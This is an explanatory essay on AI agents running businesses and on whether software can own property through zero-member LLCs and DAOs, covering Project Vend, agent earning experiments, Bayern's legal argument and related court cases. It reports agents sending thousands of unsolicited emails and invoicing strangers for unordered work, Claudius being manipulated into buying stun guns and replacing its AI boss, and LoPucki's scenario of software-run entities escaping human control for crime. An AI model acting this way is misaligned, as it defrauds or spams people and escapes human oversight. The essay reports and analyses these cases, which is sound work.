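The best-known attempts to let AI run a business involve vending machines. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, created Vending-Bench, a test in which language models manage a simulated vending business. Anthropic and Andon Labs then set up Project Vend, a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, to find out whether a model could manage money and stock for weeks at a time. Anthropic called the shopkeeper, a version of its model Claude, "Claudius". The shop lost money in its first trial, which lasted about a month in spring 2025.

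By August 2025, seven machines were running in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, the prices and the suppliers, and customers could ask them for special orders on Slack, a workplace messaging service. People from Andon Labs restocked the machines when an agent asked and charged it a fee, which makes the accounts more realistic than if the labour had been free.

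In the second phase, Anthropic put Claudius under an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash, who set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message, Seymour Cash congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, which was 208 per cent of the target. That is a lot for what Anthropic described as a small fridge in a corner, but a shop can have high revenue and still lose money if it sells its goods for less than it paid for them.

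Claudius did much worse at *The Wall Street Journal*, whose staff tried to get things for nothing. Blockworks recounts that one employee showed it a PDF "proving" that the business was a public-benefit corporation devoted to fun. Claudius ordered a live fish, offered to buy stun guns and agreed to replace its AI boss with a journalist. "Profits collapsed," the newspaper reported. Anthropic suggested that the model's working memory had filled up. Andon Labs then ran more simulations with newer models and got encouraging results.

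Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) in June that six months after its installation the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he didn't think people could now do much better. He also said AI agents were running real businesses, hiring staff and passing government labour inspections.

Petersson's company sets up these experiments, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the models improved enough over that year to make it plausible that a shop that once lost money now runs well enough for its makers to find it boring. Whether such a shop meets the condition in Qu and colleagues' paper depends on whether its accounts include the cost of inference. A shopkeeper's profit is usually what remains after paying for stock and labour, and an automaton would have to pay for its own inference out of that profit.

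The shops also had advantages that an automaton lacks, because Anthropic provided a location and a building full of customers who already knew about the experiment. The profits belonged to the companies, since nobody set Claudius up to own the fridge or its revenue.

### Work that passes inspection

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. It measures how often judges consider an agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index appeared. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

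The higher success rate reduces how much an agent spends on failed attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $5 in computing, again an invented figure. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, an agent needs an average of 40 attempts, or $200, for each acceptable result. At 41.3 per cent, it needs about 2.4 attempts, or $12. Many jobs that would have lost money for an agent in 2025 could therefore be profitable a year later.

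But the index measures accepted work, not profit. The agents receive a brief and the files they need. They don't have to find the client, agree on a price, persuade anyone to trust them or wait for payment. A client who gets two bad animations may not stay for a third attempt, so an agent with real clients can't always make up for its failures with later successes.

Qu and colleagues call this an "evidence gap". They say that agents in benchmarks earn enough on a range of tasks to cover their computing, storage and other costs, but that the benchmarks mostly test one task at a time. An agent running a business has to keep working while prices change, platforms ban automated accounts and strangers try to trick it into sending them its money. They cite one report, by Benavides, of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, which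 may have covered the cost of writing them, but only an agent using a very cheap model could support itself that way.

### Finding a customer

Agents that have to find their own customers have mostly earned very little. Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (September 2026) reported on a test in which Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents a computer, a bank account with $300, a way to take card payments, an email inbox and an instruction to make as much money as it could. After 72 hours, their combined revenue was zero. They had sent 2,797 emails and $12,431 in invoices to strangers for work that nobody had requested.

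Few people would manage to start a business in three days either, so the invoices are more worrying than the lack of sales. A person who bills strangers for work they never ordered may be committing fraud, and an automaton's first two laws would forbid such invoices. The seven agents weren't automatons, but the test supports COAI Research's concern about what a model will do when its only goal is to make money.

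Longer experiments have done slightly better. *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* describes a software company with eleven AI agents and one human board member, who set the direction but did none of the work. The agents completed 1,507 tasks and launched seven products, but spent about $24 on computing for every dollar they earned. The report concludes that the bottleneck was getting products to customers, not building them.

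Auto Company, an anonymous project with fourteen agents, came to the same view after earning nothing. Its post-mortem, *An AI tried to build a company. It failed*, lists 25 products and no users. The agents couldn't sign up for social networks because they couldn't verify a phone number or email address, and more than 200 unsolicited emails got no replies. The project blames the failure on identity, because an AI that "can build anything" still cannot be a person.

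This only partly explains why Auto Company's agents earned nothing, since Bottleneck Labs' agents had a bank account and an inbox and earned nothing either. Auto Company's agents packaged the same data on AI prices in six ways, but developers could already get prices from the tools they used, so even a person with identity documents might have struggled to sell it. The project puts its monthly cost at $0, but repeating the experiment requires a subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code, so somebody was paying for the inference.

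*OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment closer to Wen's. Its researchers deployed six agents whose only purpose was to keep themselves running, on the principle that each had to earn its continued existence. According to a post on its blog, the first agent, sami, had earned $50 and spent $2,370 after 79 days, at $30 a day. One publishing platform had banned it and another had suspended it, without giving reasons. A marketplace for AI agents had rejected all its bids, a second marketplace never produced any work, and a rate limit made a fifth channel impractical.

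The costs are uncertain, because an earlier post by sami, from day 58, put the budget at $15 a day. Even at that rate, 79 days would have cost $1,185, and $50 would have covered about 4 per cent. In the same post, sami acknowledges that somebody else set the budget. By its own account, sami had practically no way to earn anything for the last 39 days, yet it was still running. Someone must have kept paying, so the rule that agents had to earn their continued existence wasn't strictly enforced, at least for sami.

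The one apparent success is an agent called Earendel, whose owner says in *I gave my AI agent $50* that it reached its goal of earning $750 to buy a computer. On the first day, it designed a free collection of AI prompts, made a website and earned $3.55 from one person who chose to pay. The next day, the owner's Reddit post got more than 200,000 views, and eight people paid for the free product. The agent made the product, but the owner found the audience, and at least some buyers seem to have paid because they liked the story. The $750 was also a one-off target, not a regular income that would cover the cost of inference.

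A human partner doesn't guarantee success. *30 days building with ClawdBot. $47 revenue, $411 overhead* describes an owner who started more than a dozen projects with an agent in a month and made one sale. The agent built a payment system even though the owner already had one that worked. On the day of the report, the owner also landed a client worth $3,000, enough to pay for seven months of overheads, but it isn't clear how much the agent contributed to that.

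Most of these reports date from the first half of 2026 and come from the people, or agents, who ran the experiments. Today's models are much more capable, and an agent that has found a profitable niche might have good reason not to write about it. In all of these accounts, agents can make products far more easily than they can find buyers.

### How many automatons pay their way

Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reported that more than 18,000 Automatons were registered within days of the launch. Wen told TBPN that thousands of them were regularly checking for new versions of the software and deciding whether to upgrade. Other people launched a meme coin called CONWAY, which was supposed to give Wen part of its trading fees. Its market value briefly passed $11 million, then fell sharply. As with Truth Terminal, excitement about the agents may have made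 more money than their work did.

There appears to be no published count of automatons that have covered their costs. Registrations show only that someone started an agent, and the credits drained from Wen's account show only that agents were spending. When TBPN asked what was earning money, Wen mentioned prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and software subscriptions. He was deliberately vague because agents, like human traders, would not advertise a profitable strategy. That is a reasonable ground for keeping strategies private, but a total of how many agents had more money than they started with would not reveal them.

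Wen expects a few agents to do very well and most to fail, as with start-ups. If he is right, the average income would be a poor guide to what the typical automaton earns. If one agent made $100,000 and 999 made nothing, the average income would be $100, but 999 agents would still stop.

Fortune Cat's article is one of the few accounts from inside the system. After more than 230 hours, Fortune Cat had about $7.61 in credits. It names reader tips for technical articles as its main source of income but doesn't say how much they brought in. The article ends with a wallet address for tips. Without the starting balance, one can't tell whether the $7.61 was left over from a gift or saved from income.

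Fortune Cat had also started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped running by then. This was partly intentional, because most were temporary workers with tasks of four hours at most. Others stopped because of network problems or because Fortune Cat had given them too little money. The child agents were more like subcontractors than the independent offspring in Wen's documentation, so their number doesn't show that Fortune Cat had earned enough to reproduce.

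A separate platform, Build or Die, also stops agents when their deposits run out. *The Graveyard*, its list of stopped agents, had 66 entries by May 2026, each with an epitaph. One agent woke up 950 times to offer a service, and "nobody came". Another spent $2.61 building a website where visitors would each earn five dollars for watching advertisements. Several still had money when their users switched them off. The list includes only stopped agents, so it can't show what share of agents succeeded.

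### Buterin's objection

Two days after Wen's announcement, Vitalik Buterin replied on X, "Bro, this is wrong." His main complaint, quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, was that such agents lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning roughly how long and indirect the path is from an AI's action to a person who notices and corrects it. A chatbot's user can object to a bad answer at once, but if an automaton pursues a bad idea for a week, its creator may find out only by reading the logs.

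Buterin wrote that the result for now is "slop", meaning low-quality content, when AI could be solving useful problems for people. He expects a greater risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. He had made a similar argument in January 2025, when he contrasted independent, self-replicating AI with AI that works as "mecha suits for the human mind".

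He also objected to the word "sovereign", because the agents depend on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought Wen was encouraging people to believe that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored".

The defenders mostly argued for the value of experiments. Nader Dabit, formerly of the blockchain company Eigen Labs, said that people in the Ethereum community wrote and talked a lot but built too little that was new. He argued that if the Automaton was a bad idea, it could be left to fail on its own, and that it had already inspired others to try something better. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, thought it was futile to tell people what not to build and preferred to shape the platforms such agents run on. Wen presented openness as a safety measure, since others can watch a public project develop.

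Buterin's point about central providers still holds. An automaton that pays for a service is a customer, and the supplier can usually refuse to serve it.

The argument about feedback is less one-sided, because customers give feedback too. An agent that lives on voluntary payments loses money when its product is bad, so it may learn of the problem sooner than a subsidised agent would. Wen's second law, which requires agents to live by honest work, relies on this. But this feedback comes only from buyers. The strangers who received 2,797 emails from Bottleneck Labs' agents could not charge for the nuisance, and an agent that sent a million emails to find one customer might well break even. COAI Research adds that the market would protect people even less if most of an agent's customers were other agents.

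Christopher took a middle position, wanting more such experiments but in controlled settings, and suggested that Ethereum's developers build a sandbox for them. A sandbox would be a good place to test whether an agent that is nearly out of money still obeys its first law. It could not show whether an automaton can earn a living, because that requires customers who are free to spend their money elsewhere.

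## The zero-member LLC argument

An AI agent can have the only key to its wallet and still own nothing in law, because software is not a legal person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already offers a way around this. A founder puts everything into an LLC, gives a program control of it, and withdraws. The LLC would then have no owner and would itself own whatever the program bought.

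In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that became ownerless by buying back all its own shares, much as terra0's forest would buy back its tokens. Bayern took up the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), because Bitcoin had made it practical for software to handle its own money. He also chose a more suitable legal form, the LLC. A corporation's managers must be humans, as *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* points out, whereas companies can manage other kinds of firm. An LLC is especially flexible because its operating agreement can replace many of state law's default rules.

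### Four steps

Consider again the vending machine in a railway station, which controls its own money but belongs to the company that bought it. Suppose instead that an engineer named Maya builds the machine and follows the procedure that Bayern set out in 2015 in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*:

1. Maya forms an LLC by filing the paperwork with a state, and becomes its only member.
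2. The company adopts an operating agreement that commits it to act on the decisions of the machine's software.
3. Maya transfers the machine to the company, together with any rights in the software.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The company remains a legal person. When the software orders snacks, the company owes the supplier. It can sue a supplier that sends mouldy crisps, and a customer who breaks a tooth can sue it. Bayern claims only that the company can own property, make contracts and go to court, and leaves constitutional rights aside.

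The second step works because a computer's output can already bind people. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern mentions a colleague who was due a pay rise through a bulk computer process. Perhaps no one knew the new figure, but the employer still owed it. If an agreement can adopt one output of a program, Bayern reasons, it can adopt all of them. He stresses in *In the Company of Robots* (2021), a chapter of his later book, that the software doesn't have to be intelligent. But a court must be able to verify the software's output, so Maya's machine would need something like a reliable log of its orders.

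The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a founder can make the LLC's operating agreement as precise as necessary.

Maya would still be liable for her own negligence after leaving the company, because an LLC doesn't shield its members from that liability. A customer who got an electric shock could sue her for building the machine badly. Somebody must also answer lawsuits against the company, because a court can rule against a defendant that doesn't respond. Bayern suggests hiring a lawyer at the start whose only power is to defend the company. Unlike a smart contract, the company would also cost money when idle, since an LLC typically has to pay state fees and maintain an address for legal papers. A state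 can dissolve an LLC that stops complying.

### Ninety days without members

The first three steps are fairly routine, so the dispute is mostly about the fourth. Several states base their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law written by the Uniform Law Commission. Under this act, a company must dissolve after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

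A company can lose its last member in ordinary circumstances. Bayern describes an LLC that holds a family's assets, with the parents as its members. When the second parent dies, the children have thirty days to decide whether to take over. The company may have no members during that time, but nobody would want it to disappear.

Maya's company would dissolve 90 days after she left, unless its operating agreement can override the rule. Bayern thinks it can, because most of the act's rules are defaults, which apply only if the agreement doesn't provide otherwise. The act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change includes the members' right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud or oppression, but not the 90-day rule. In 2014 Bayern acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight. The official comment on the act's 2013 revision makes that unlikely, because it classes all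 the grounds for dissolution as defaults except dissolution by a court or by state officials.

So an agreement could apparently replace the 90-day limit with 90 years, or remove it. But a rule that gives a family more time to settle an estate doesn't obviously allow a company to operate without members permanently, and a sceptical judge would probably raise that objection first.

The wording differs from state to state:

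| Law | Relevant provision | Effect on a company without members |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | Dissolution after 90 days without members | The operating agreement can apparently change or remove the limit |
| New York | Dissolution when there are no members, with an exception for 180 days or another period in the operating agreement | The agreement can set a longer period |
| Delaware | A general policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract | Supports unusual agreements, but contains nothing specific about members |
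| Virginia | A company can start without members, and there is no default deadline for replacing the last one | Favourable |
| Nevada | A company must have at least one member once it is in business, subject to an exception elsewhere in the statute | Unfavourable |

New York's text gives Bayern more direct support than Delaware's policy, because it expressly lets the agreement set the period. But a period normally ends, and the exception seems meant to give a company time to find a new member, so an agreement that set the period as "forever" would stretch the exception. Delaware's policy favours enforcing whatever the founder wrote, but a judge could accept that policy and still hold that an LLC needs a member.

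Bayern's argument works even if only one state allows LLCs without members, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its membership and management (the internal affairs doctrine). A memberless company formed in Virginia could therefore run vending machines in Nevada. It would normally have to register there as an out-of-state company, but Bayern says registration doesn't usually change a company's internal arrangements.

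Nevada is also where the doctrine would matter most, because the state's membership rule applies to companies "at all times" after they begin business, according to FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.151. Filing requirements*. That rule governs companies formed under Nevada law, so Maya would form hers elsewhere.

### After the founder leaves

An agreement normally has parties, and once Maya has withdrawn, no person who agreed to this one is left. One possible answer is that the company itself can be a party, since it still exists after its founder has gone. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) allows for this in its version of the steps. Another possible answer is that an operating agreement isn't an ordinary contract between two people. A sole owner can adopt one, and Minnesota's statute, as Bayern reads it, allows a company to have an operating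 agreement before it has any members.

These answers make it plausible that the agreement survives, but not that anyone would enforce it. Suppose a technician alters the software so that it sends him the takings. In an ordinary LLC, a member could object. Maya's company has no members, so the company itself would have to sue, and the software he altered controls whether it does. A supplier might eventually investigate if it went unpaid, but would have no reason to look at the code as long as it was paid on time.

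The founder's departure also makes the rules hard to change. Bayern and colleagues warn that a company without people inside it may be unable to adapt when circumstances change. It could hire a programmer to update the software, but the programmer might then become the only person with real influence over the company, and company law gives programmers no formal role.

Maya might not have given up her financial interest either. Under the uniform act's default rules, any payments the company makes to its members before it dissolves go in equal shares to current and former members. As the only former member, she could be the one person entitled to them. The operating agreement can easily override this, as Bayern notes, but if she forgot the clause, she would still have a stake in the profits.

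### Scherer's reading of the statutes

Matthew Scherer, who has written widely on AI regulation, rejected Bayern's interpretation in a series of blog posts and in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He thinks LLC statutes assume throughout that a company has members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on his reading a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. The statutes also provide for members or managers to run the company. New York's refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggested to Scherer that the legislature expected humans to have ultimate control.

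Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets a company survive for a time without members. If the definition were strict, a company would stop being an LLC on its first day without members, leaving nothing to preserve. Since 1953 the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters not to put substantive rules in definitions. The pronouns are weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

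Bayern's answer on management is less complete. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as one that isn't manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers still counts as member-managed. But the act also gives control of a member-managed company to its members, and in Maya's case there are none. The operating agreement has to replace this rule too. It probably can, since the act lets an agreement govern the company's activities and how the company conducts them.

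Scherer also relied on a 1934 New York decision that treated dissolution as the end of a corporation's legal existence. Bayern points out that a higher court reversed the decision the following year, and that under modern statutes a dissolved company can still sue, defend itself and sell property while it settles its affairs. This can take years, and people who aren't members can manage it. Even if Bayern is wrong about the 90-day rule, Maya's company wouldn't cease to exist on the ninety-first day, though it would be supposed to pay its debts and close.

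Bayern's best evidence against the claim that members are essential is the "shelf LLC", a company formed in advance and set aside until it is needed. The uniform act is designed to let such companies start with no members. But a shelf company lacks members only temporarily, as does the family company in Bayern's other example. Bayern acknowledges that a shelf company is different from one that software runs permanently. The examples refute the view that an LLC can never lack members, but they are consistent with Scherer's broader view that an LLC must be meant to have some.

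### The robot's house

Scherer expects courts to reject the arrangement as absurd even if the literal wording allows it. Bayern asks how such a case would arise. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that no person is behind the company and go to court.

The neighbours would need a legal claim, and it isn't clear that living next to a robot gives them one. If the court dissolved the company anyway, it would have to decide what to do with the house. Making the seller take it back and refund the price would give the seller a $40,000 profit for no good reason. A company that had provided online storage for years might have completed millions of transactions, which no court would want to reverse.

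Bayern adds that business law has often accepted structures that first looked like loopholes, including the company with a single owner. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the English courts recognised such a company although many people believed that Parliament had never intended to allow one. The case is a fair precedent for judicial flexibility, but it involved a company with a human owner who could answer questions, unlike a zero-member LLC.

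The house is also a convenient example because nobody has lost any money. Courts are more likely to hear about a company that hasn't paid its bills. Suppose the robot's LLC owes a builder $50,000 and has $10,000 left. The builder's lawyer might argue that the arrangement was a sham and that the founder should pay the remaining $40,000. A judge who sympathised with the builder would have a practical reason to prefer Scherer's reading, but the judge in Bayern's example has no such reason.

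### Two companies that own each other

Bayern has a fallback in case a court requires an LLC to have members. Maya forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives both an operating agreement that defers to the software. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so the 90-day rule never applies. Corporate statutes often bar companies from voting shares held in a circle, because directors could otherwise use those votes to stay in power. LLC statutes generally have no such restriction, and the software would remain in charge even if neither company voted.

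This avoids Scherer's argument from the definition, since each company has a member that is a legal person. But it could give the software more power than Maya intended. By default, the sole member of an LLC can rewrite its operating agreement. Each company could therefore rewrite the other's agreement, so software that directs both could change the rules meant to bind it. Maya would have to forbid this in both agreements.

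A founder could instead keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers, who each receive a small fee for joining. Any new decision needs 990 votes, but 20 members promise always to vote no. That leaves at most 980 votes, so the software stays in control. Bayern (2019), in a post for the University of Oxford's law blogs, asks whether this really differs from an LLC with no members.

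One difference is that the 1,000 people still own the company. A member can ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, although courts rarely agree. The promises may not be very secure either, since people who sold their votes for a small fee might sell them again for a larger one. A company like this would be self-owning only in practice, whereas two companies that own each other have no human owner even indirectly. According to Bayern, Scherer appears to accept that founders could get much the same practical result whatever the statutes mean.

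### States that compete for companies

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts Bayern's legal argument but finds the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki uses that name for legal entities without human controllers and predicts that they will do best in crime. The police can't arrest a program or deter it with the threat of prison. One of LoPucki's examples is an assassination brokerage that matches killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies. The legal entity would give the program an identity under which it could do business with people who didn't know that software was in charge.

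LoPucki doesn't expect American states to prevent this, because they compete for the fees that companies pay to register. A company can register in one state, operate in another and later move its registration. If New York banned companies without members, founders could register in Virginia instead, and existing companies could move their registration there. New York would lose the fees without getting rid of the companies, so it would have little reason to act alone. LoPucki argues that when companies can choose their regulator and don't want to be regulated, there is no meaningful regulation.

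Enforcement would be difficult even in a state that did act. Most states don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had software in charge. Bayern agrees that a founder could invent a member.

The argument about competition is persuasive within its scope. A state can require members, as Nevada does, but its rule doesn't apply to companies formed in New York or Virginia, and the internal affairs doctrine protects those companies when they do business in other states. Congress could impose one rule on every state. LoPucki observes, however, that the federal government let the competition continue even after a corporate scandal and a financial crisis, and a company could still move abroad.

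It is less clear how much an LLC would help a criminal program. The rogue programs that Adam Back worried about in 1998 needed digital money but no company. An LLC would make dealing with banks and landlords easier, but would also give victims an address and a defendant to sue. In 2014 Bayern proposed that states take advantage of this by recognising software-run companies only if they pay an annual fee, accept legal papers electronically and obey court judgments. Honest founders might welcome these terms, but LoPucki is mainly worried about dishonest ones.

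LoPucki also thought that software might already be able to run a profitable business, since programs could beat champions at chess and Go. But agents that have had to find their own customers have earned little, so a shortage of customers may hold back algorithmic entities more than the law does.

### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

The 2017 study by Bayern and colleagues looked for similar loopholes in three European legal systems. German lawyers have debated the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since 1915. A GmbH, the German counterpart of an LLC, can lose its last member if it acquires all its own shares or inherits them from its only owner. Under the prevailing view, it may then exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. Some scholars think dissolution begins automatically, while others think the company only has a duty to start it.

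One of the main German objections is that a company without members has no functioning body to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that software could make them. However, German law also requires a GmbH's directors to be human, so even if the last owner could perhaps leave, the company would still need a person as director.

Swiss law doesn't allow a corporation to own all its own shares, either directly or through a subsidiary. A Swiss foundation is more promising because it never has members. It consists of assets dedicated to a purpose, such as maintaining a public garden. However, its trustees must be human, the government expects at least three of them, and a public authority supervises the foundation permanently.

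A foundation also has to benefit someone. If Maya's machine sold cheap food to travellers as a non-profit, it might qualify. A foundation whose only purpose was to keep the machine's software running for its own sake might not, although Swiss law tolerates some eccentric purposes.

In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one human director. A limited liability partnership (LLP) doesn't need a board, and although it needs two members, both can be companies. If one member leaves and the other carries on alone for more than six months, the remaining member becomes personally liable for debts. If both leave at the same moment, no member is left to be liable, and no rule automatically ends the LLP.

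A company without members probably wouldn't last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. It would also have no members to sign its accounts, so the registrar could eventually strike it off. Bayern and colleagues think it would be safer to retain two companies as members. If those companies were British, they would need human directors, so people would still be involved, though less directly.

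An entity without owners can be quite conventional, as Switzerland's foundations are. The American proposal is more radical because it also removes the human decision-makers. Maya might try to bring her LLC to Europe instead of forming a company there, but Bayern and colleagues say it is unclear how far other countries would tolerate this new use of a foreign business form.

### The company's property and the software's rights

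If a court accepted every step of Bayern's argument, Maya's LLC would have no human owner. The LLC would own the vending machine, the money and the rights in the software that she transferred to it. The software would own nothing. Saying that it owns itself is shorthand for an arrangement in which the company owns the software that directs it.

The difference would matter if somebody deleted the program. The company could perhaps sue for damage to its property, but the program would have no claim of its own. If the company sold the program, the buyer could switch it off. American agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the persons who use them, in this case the company.

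LoPucki writes that an algorithm in control of a company can exercise the company's rights, "making them effectively rights of the algorithm". This reasonably describes who makes the decisions, but the algorithm's powers come from the operating agreement. It would lose them if the company dissolved or the agreement named a different algorithm, and a second copy on another server wouldn't automatically acquire them.

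LoPucki's list of the company's rights includes privacy, free speech and political spending, which go well beyond Bayern's claim. Bayern and colleagues describe three approaches that courts might take to constitutional rights. Courts could give a software-run company the same rights as any other. They could deny it those rights, reasoning that companies have them only because people act through them. Or they could protect its property but not, for instance, its speech during elections. Bayern and colleagues don't predict which approach would prevail.

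Legal title also wouldn't stop Maya from emptying the company's wallet if she had kept a copy of the private key. The company would have a good claim against her, but the software would have to detect the theft and find a lawyer willing to take the case without payment up front.

### Attempts so far

It is unclear whether anyone has tried to create a zero-member LLC that runs on software. Neither Bayern's 2014 essay nor his 2019 reply to Scherer gives an actual example. In 2017 he and his colleagues knew of no litigation over the British versions. The company that terra0 planned for its tree in New York would have been an early test, but the project apparently never went ahead.

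In 2021 Bayern told Cambridge University Press that his ideas "already work today", though he added that everything in law is open to dispute. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* says only that setting up a company run by agents might be possible, and notes that laws denying legal personhood to AI don't address such companies.

Such a company could exist without attracting attention. Under the uniform act, the public filing contains basic details such as the company's name and address, while the operating agreement stays private. Suppliers would see an ordinary LLC that orders snacks and pays its bills, and they might not learn that it had no members unless it stopped paying them.

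## What statutes and courts say about ownerless software

No court appears to have ruled on a company with no members that follows a program. A judge deciding who owns Maya's vending machine would start from the familiar rule that software is not a legal person, which also means that nobody can sue it. Bayern guesses that if someone polled a hundred lawyers, probably all would agree that a robot can't buy real estate.

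Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or checked it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. If nobody admits to using one of the programs, a court has to find the person behind it or conclude that there was only one party, and so no contract.

Suppose a developer puts $10,000 of ether into a wallet whose only key is inside an enclave, and announces that the money now belongs to the agent. A gift needs a recipient who can own things, so the developer has arguably failed to give the money away. A court might decide that the developer has abandoned it, in which case the first person to get hold of it could perhaps keep it. Either way, the agent doesn't become the owner. Abandoning the money wouldn't protect the developer from a negligence claim if the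 agent later harmed somebody.

### Token holders as partners

Three federal cases in California involved DAOs that had never registered as companies. When people run a business together for profit without registering it, American law usually treats them as general partners, whatever they call themselves. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts, so someone with 1 per cent of the tokens could in principle have to pay a whole judgment and try to recover the other partners' shares from them.

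The first two cases concern bZx, a lending and trading service that ran on smart contracts. In August 2021, its founders transferred control from their LLC to a DAO. That November, a hacker tricked one of the developers into giving up private keys and stole about $55 million. Customers sued, and on 27 March 2023, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a federal court in San Diego held that the customers had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership. Holders of the DAO's tokens could vote on how to run the business and could share out its treasury, which made them look like co-owners. The court let the negligence claim continue against the two founders and two investment firms that held tokens.

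By then the DAO had renamed itself Ooki DAO, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, had sued it in San Francisco for offering illegal trading. The CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. On 20 December 2022 the court accepted this method and held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which can be sued under California law. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and on 8 June 2023 the court entered a default judgment that fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to shut down.

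The third case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, began when an investor lost money on the tokens of Lido, a service that pools people's ether to earn rewards. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument that Lido was not an entity that could be sued. On 18 November 2024 he held that the investor had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership and that the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly were among its partners. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the plaintiff had alleged too little about its part in running Lido.

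None of these rulings followed a trial. In *Sarcuni* and *Samuels* the courts had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and in the Ooki case no defendant appeared. The rulings still make it risky to rely on an unregistered DAO to avoid liability.

A creditor could also use these partnership cases to argue that a Plantoid's donors are partners in a small sculpture business, since they vote and may share in later income, although a court might well see them as patrons. The cases are harder to apply to an agent such as tee_hee_he, because a partnership needs at least two co-owners. If an agent has no token holders, a plaintiff would have to sue whoever built or runs it.

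### Code that nobody can own

A federal appeals court addressed ownerless software more directly in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided on 26 November 2024. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix people's cryptocurrency to make it harder to trace. The Treasury had imposed sanctions on it in 2022, partly because North Korean hackers used it, under a statute that allows the government to block the "property" of foreign persons.

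The court held that the contracts nobody could change were not property. In a procedure with more than a thousand volunteers, their developers had given up the power to alter them, and after that nobody could remove the code or stop anyone from using it. The court reasoned that nobody could own the contracts without being able to exclude others from them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

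The ruling supports the view that code can have no owner, but not the view that code can own itself, since something that isn't property has no owner of any kind. It concerned only one sanctions statute, and it didn't make the users' coins ownerless or decide whether the developers were liable for what the code did. An AI agent on a rented server would probably not qualify as ownerless under it, because the hosting company can switch the agent off.

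### DAO laws in Vermont, Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Fleischer (2023), in *The Menagerie of Organizational Forms in German Company Law*, compares company law to a zoo. Legislators are the director, who decides which species to admit, and courts and lawyers are the keepers. German courts tolerated so many crossbreeds of existing forms that for most of the twentieth century legislators saw no need for new ones. This fits Bayern's view that existing law can stretch a long way. For DAOs, however, several legislatures have created a new form or adapted an old one:

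| Law | Members | Local or human contact | Role of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont's blockchain-based LLC (2018) | The operating agreement must explain how someone becomes a member | An agent in Vermont who accepts legal papers | Can run votes and other decision procedures |
| Wyoming's DAO LLC (2021, amended 2022) | At least one at formation | An agent in Wyoming | Can share management with the members |
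| Marshall Islands' DAO law (2022) | Anyone with a quarter or more of the governance rights must prove their identity | An agent in the islands and an identified applicant | Can carry out the organisation's rules and votes |

The Vermont law that terra0 planned to use for its tree in New York allows a company to make decisions through an algorithm, but it doesn't create a company without members. Vermont's ordinary LLC statute, which follows the uniform model, covers whatever that law doesn't, so terra0's plan to hand the shares back to the company would have raised the same doubts as Bayern's.

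Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO choose to be "algorithmically managed", meaning managed by a smart contract. A 2022 amendment removed this option, which would have suited ownerless software best, and gave management to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts.

Wyoming also requires that somebody be able to update the contracts. This is sensible, since code has bugs, but it means a Wyoming DAO can't have the kind of unchangeable contract that the court's decision in *Van Loon* relied on.

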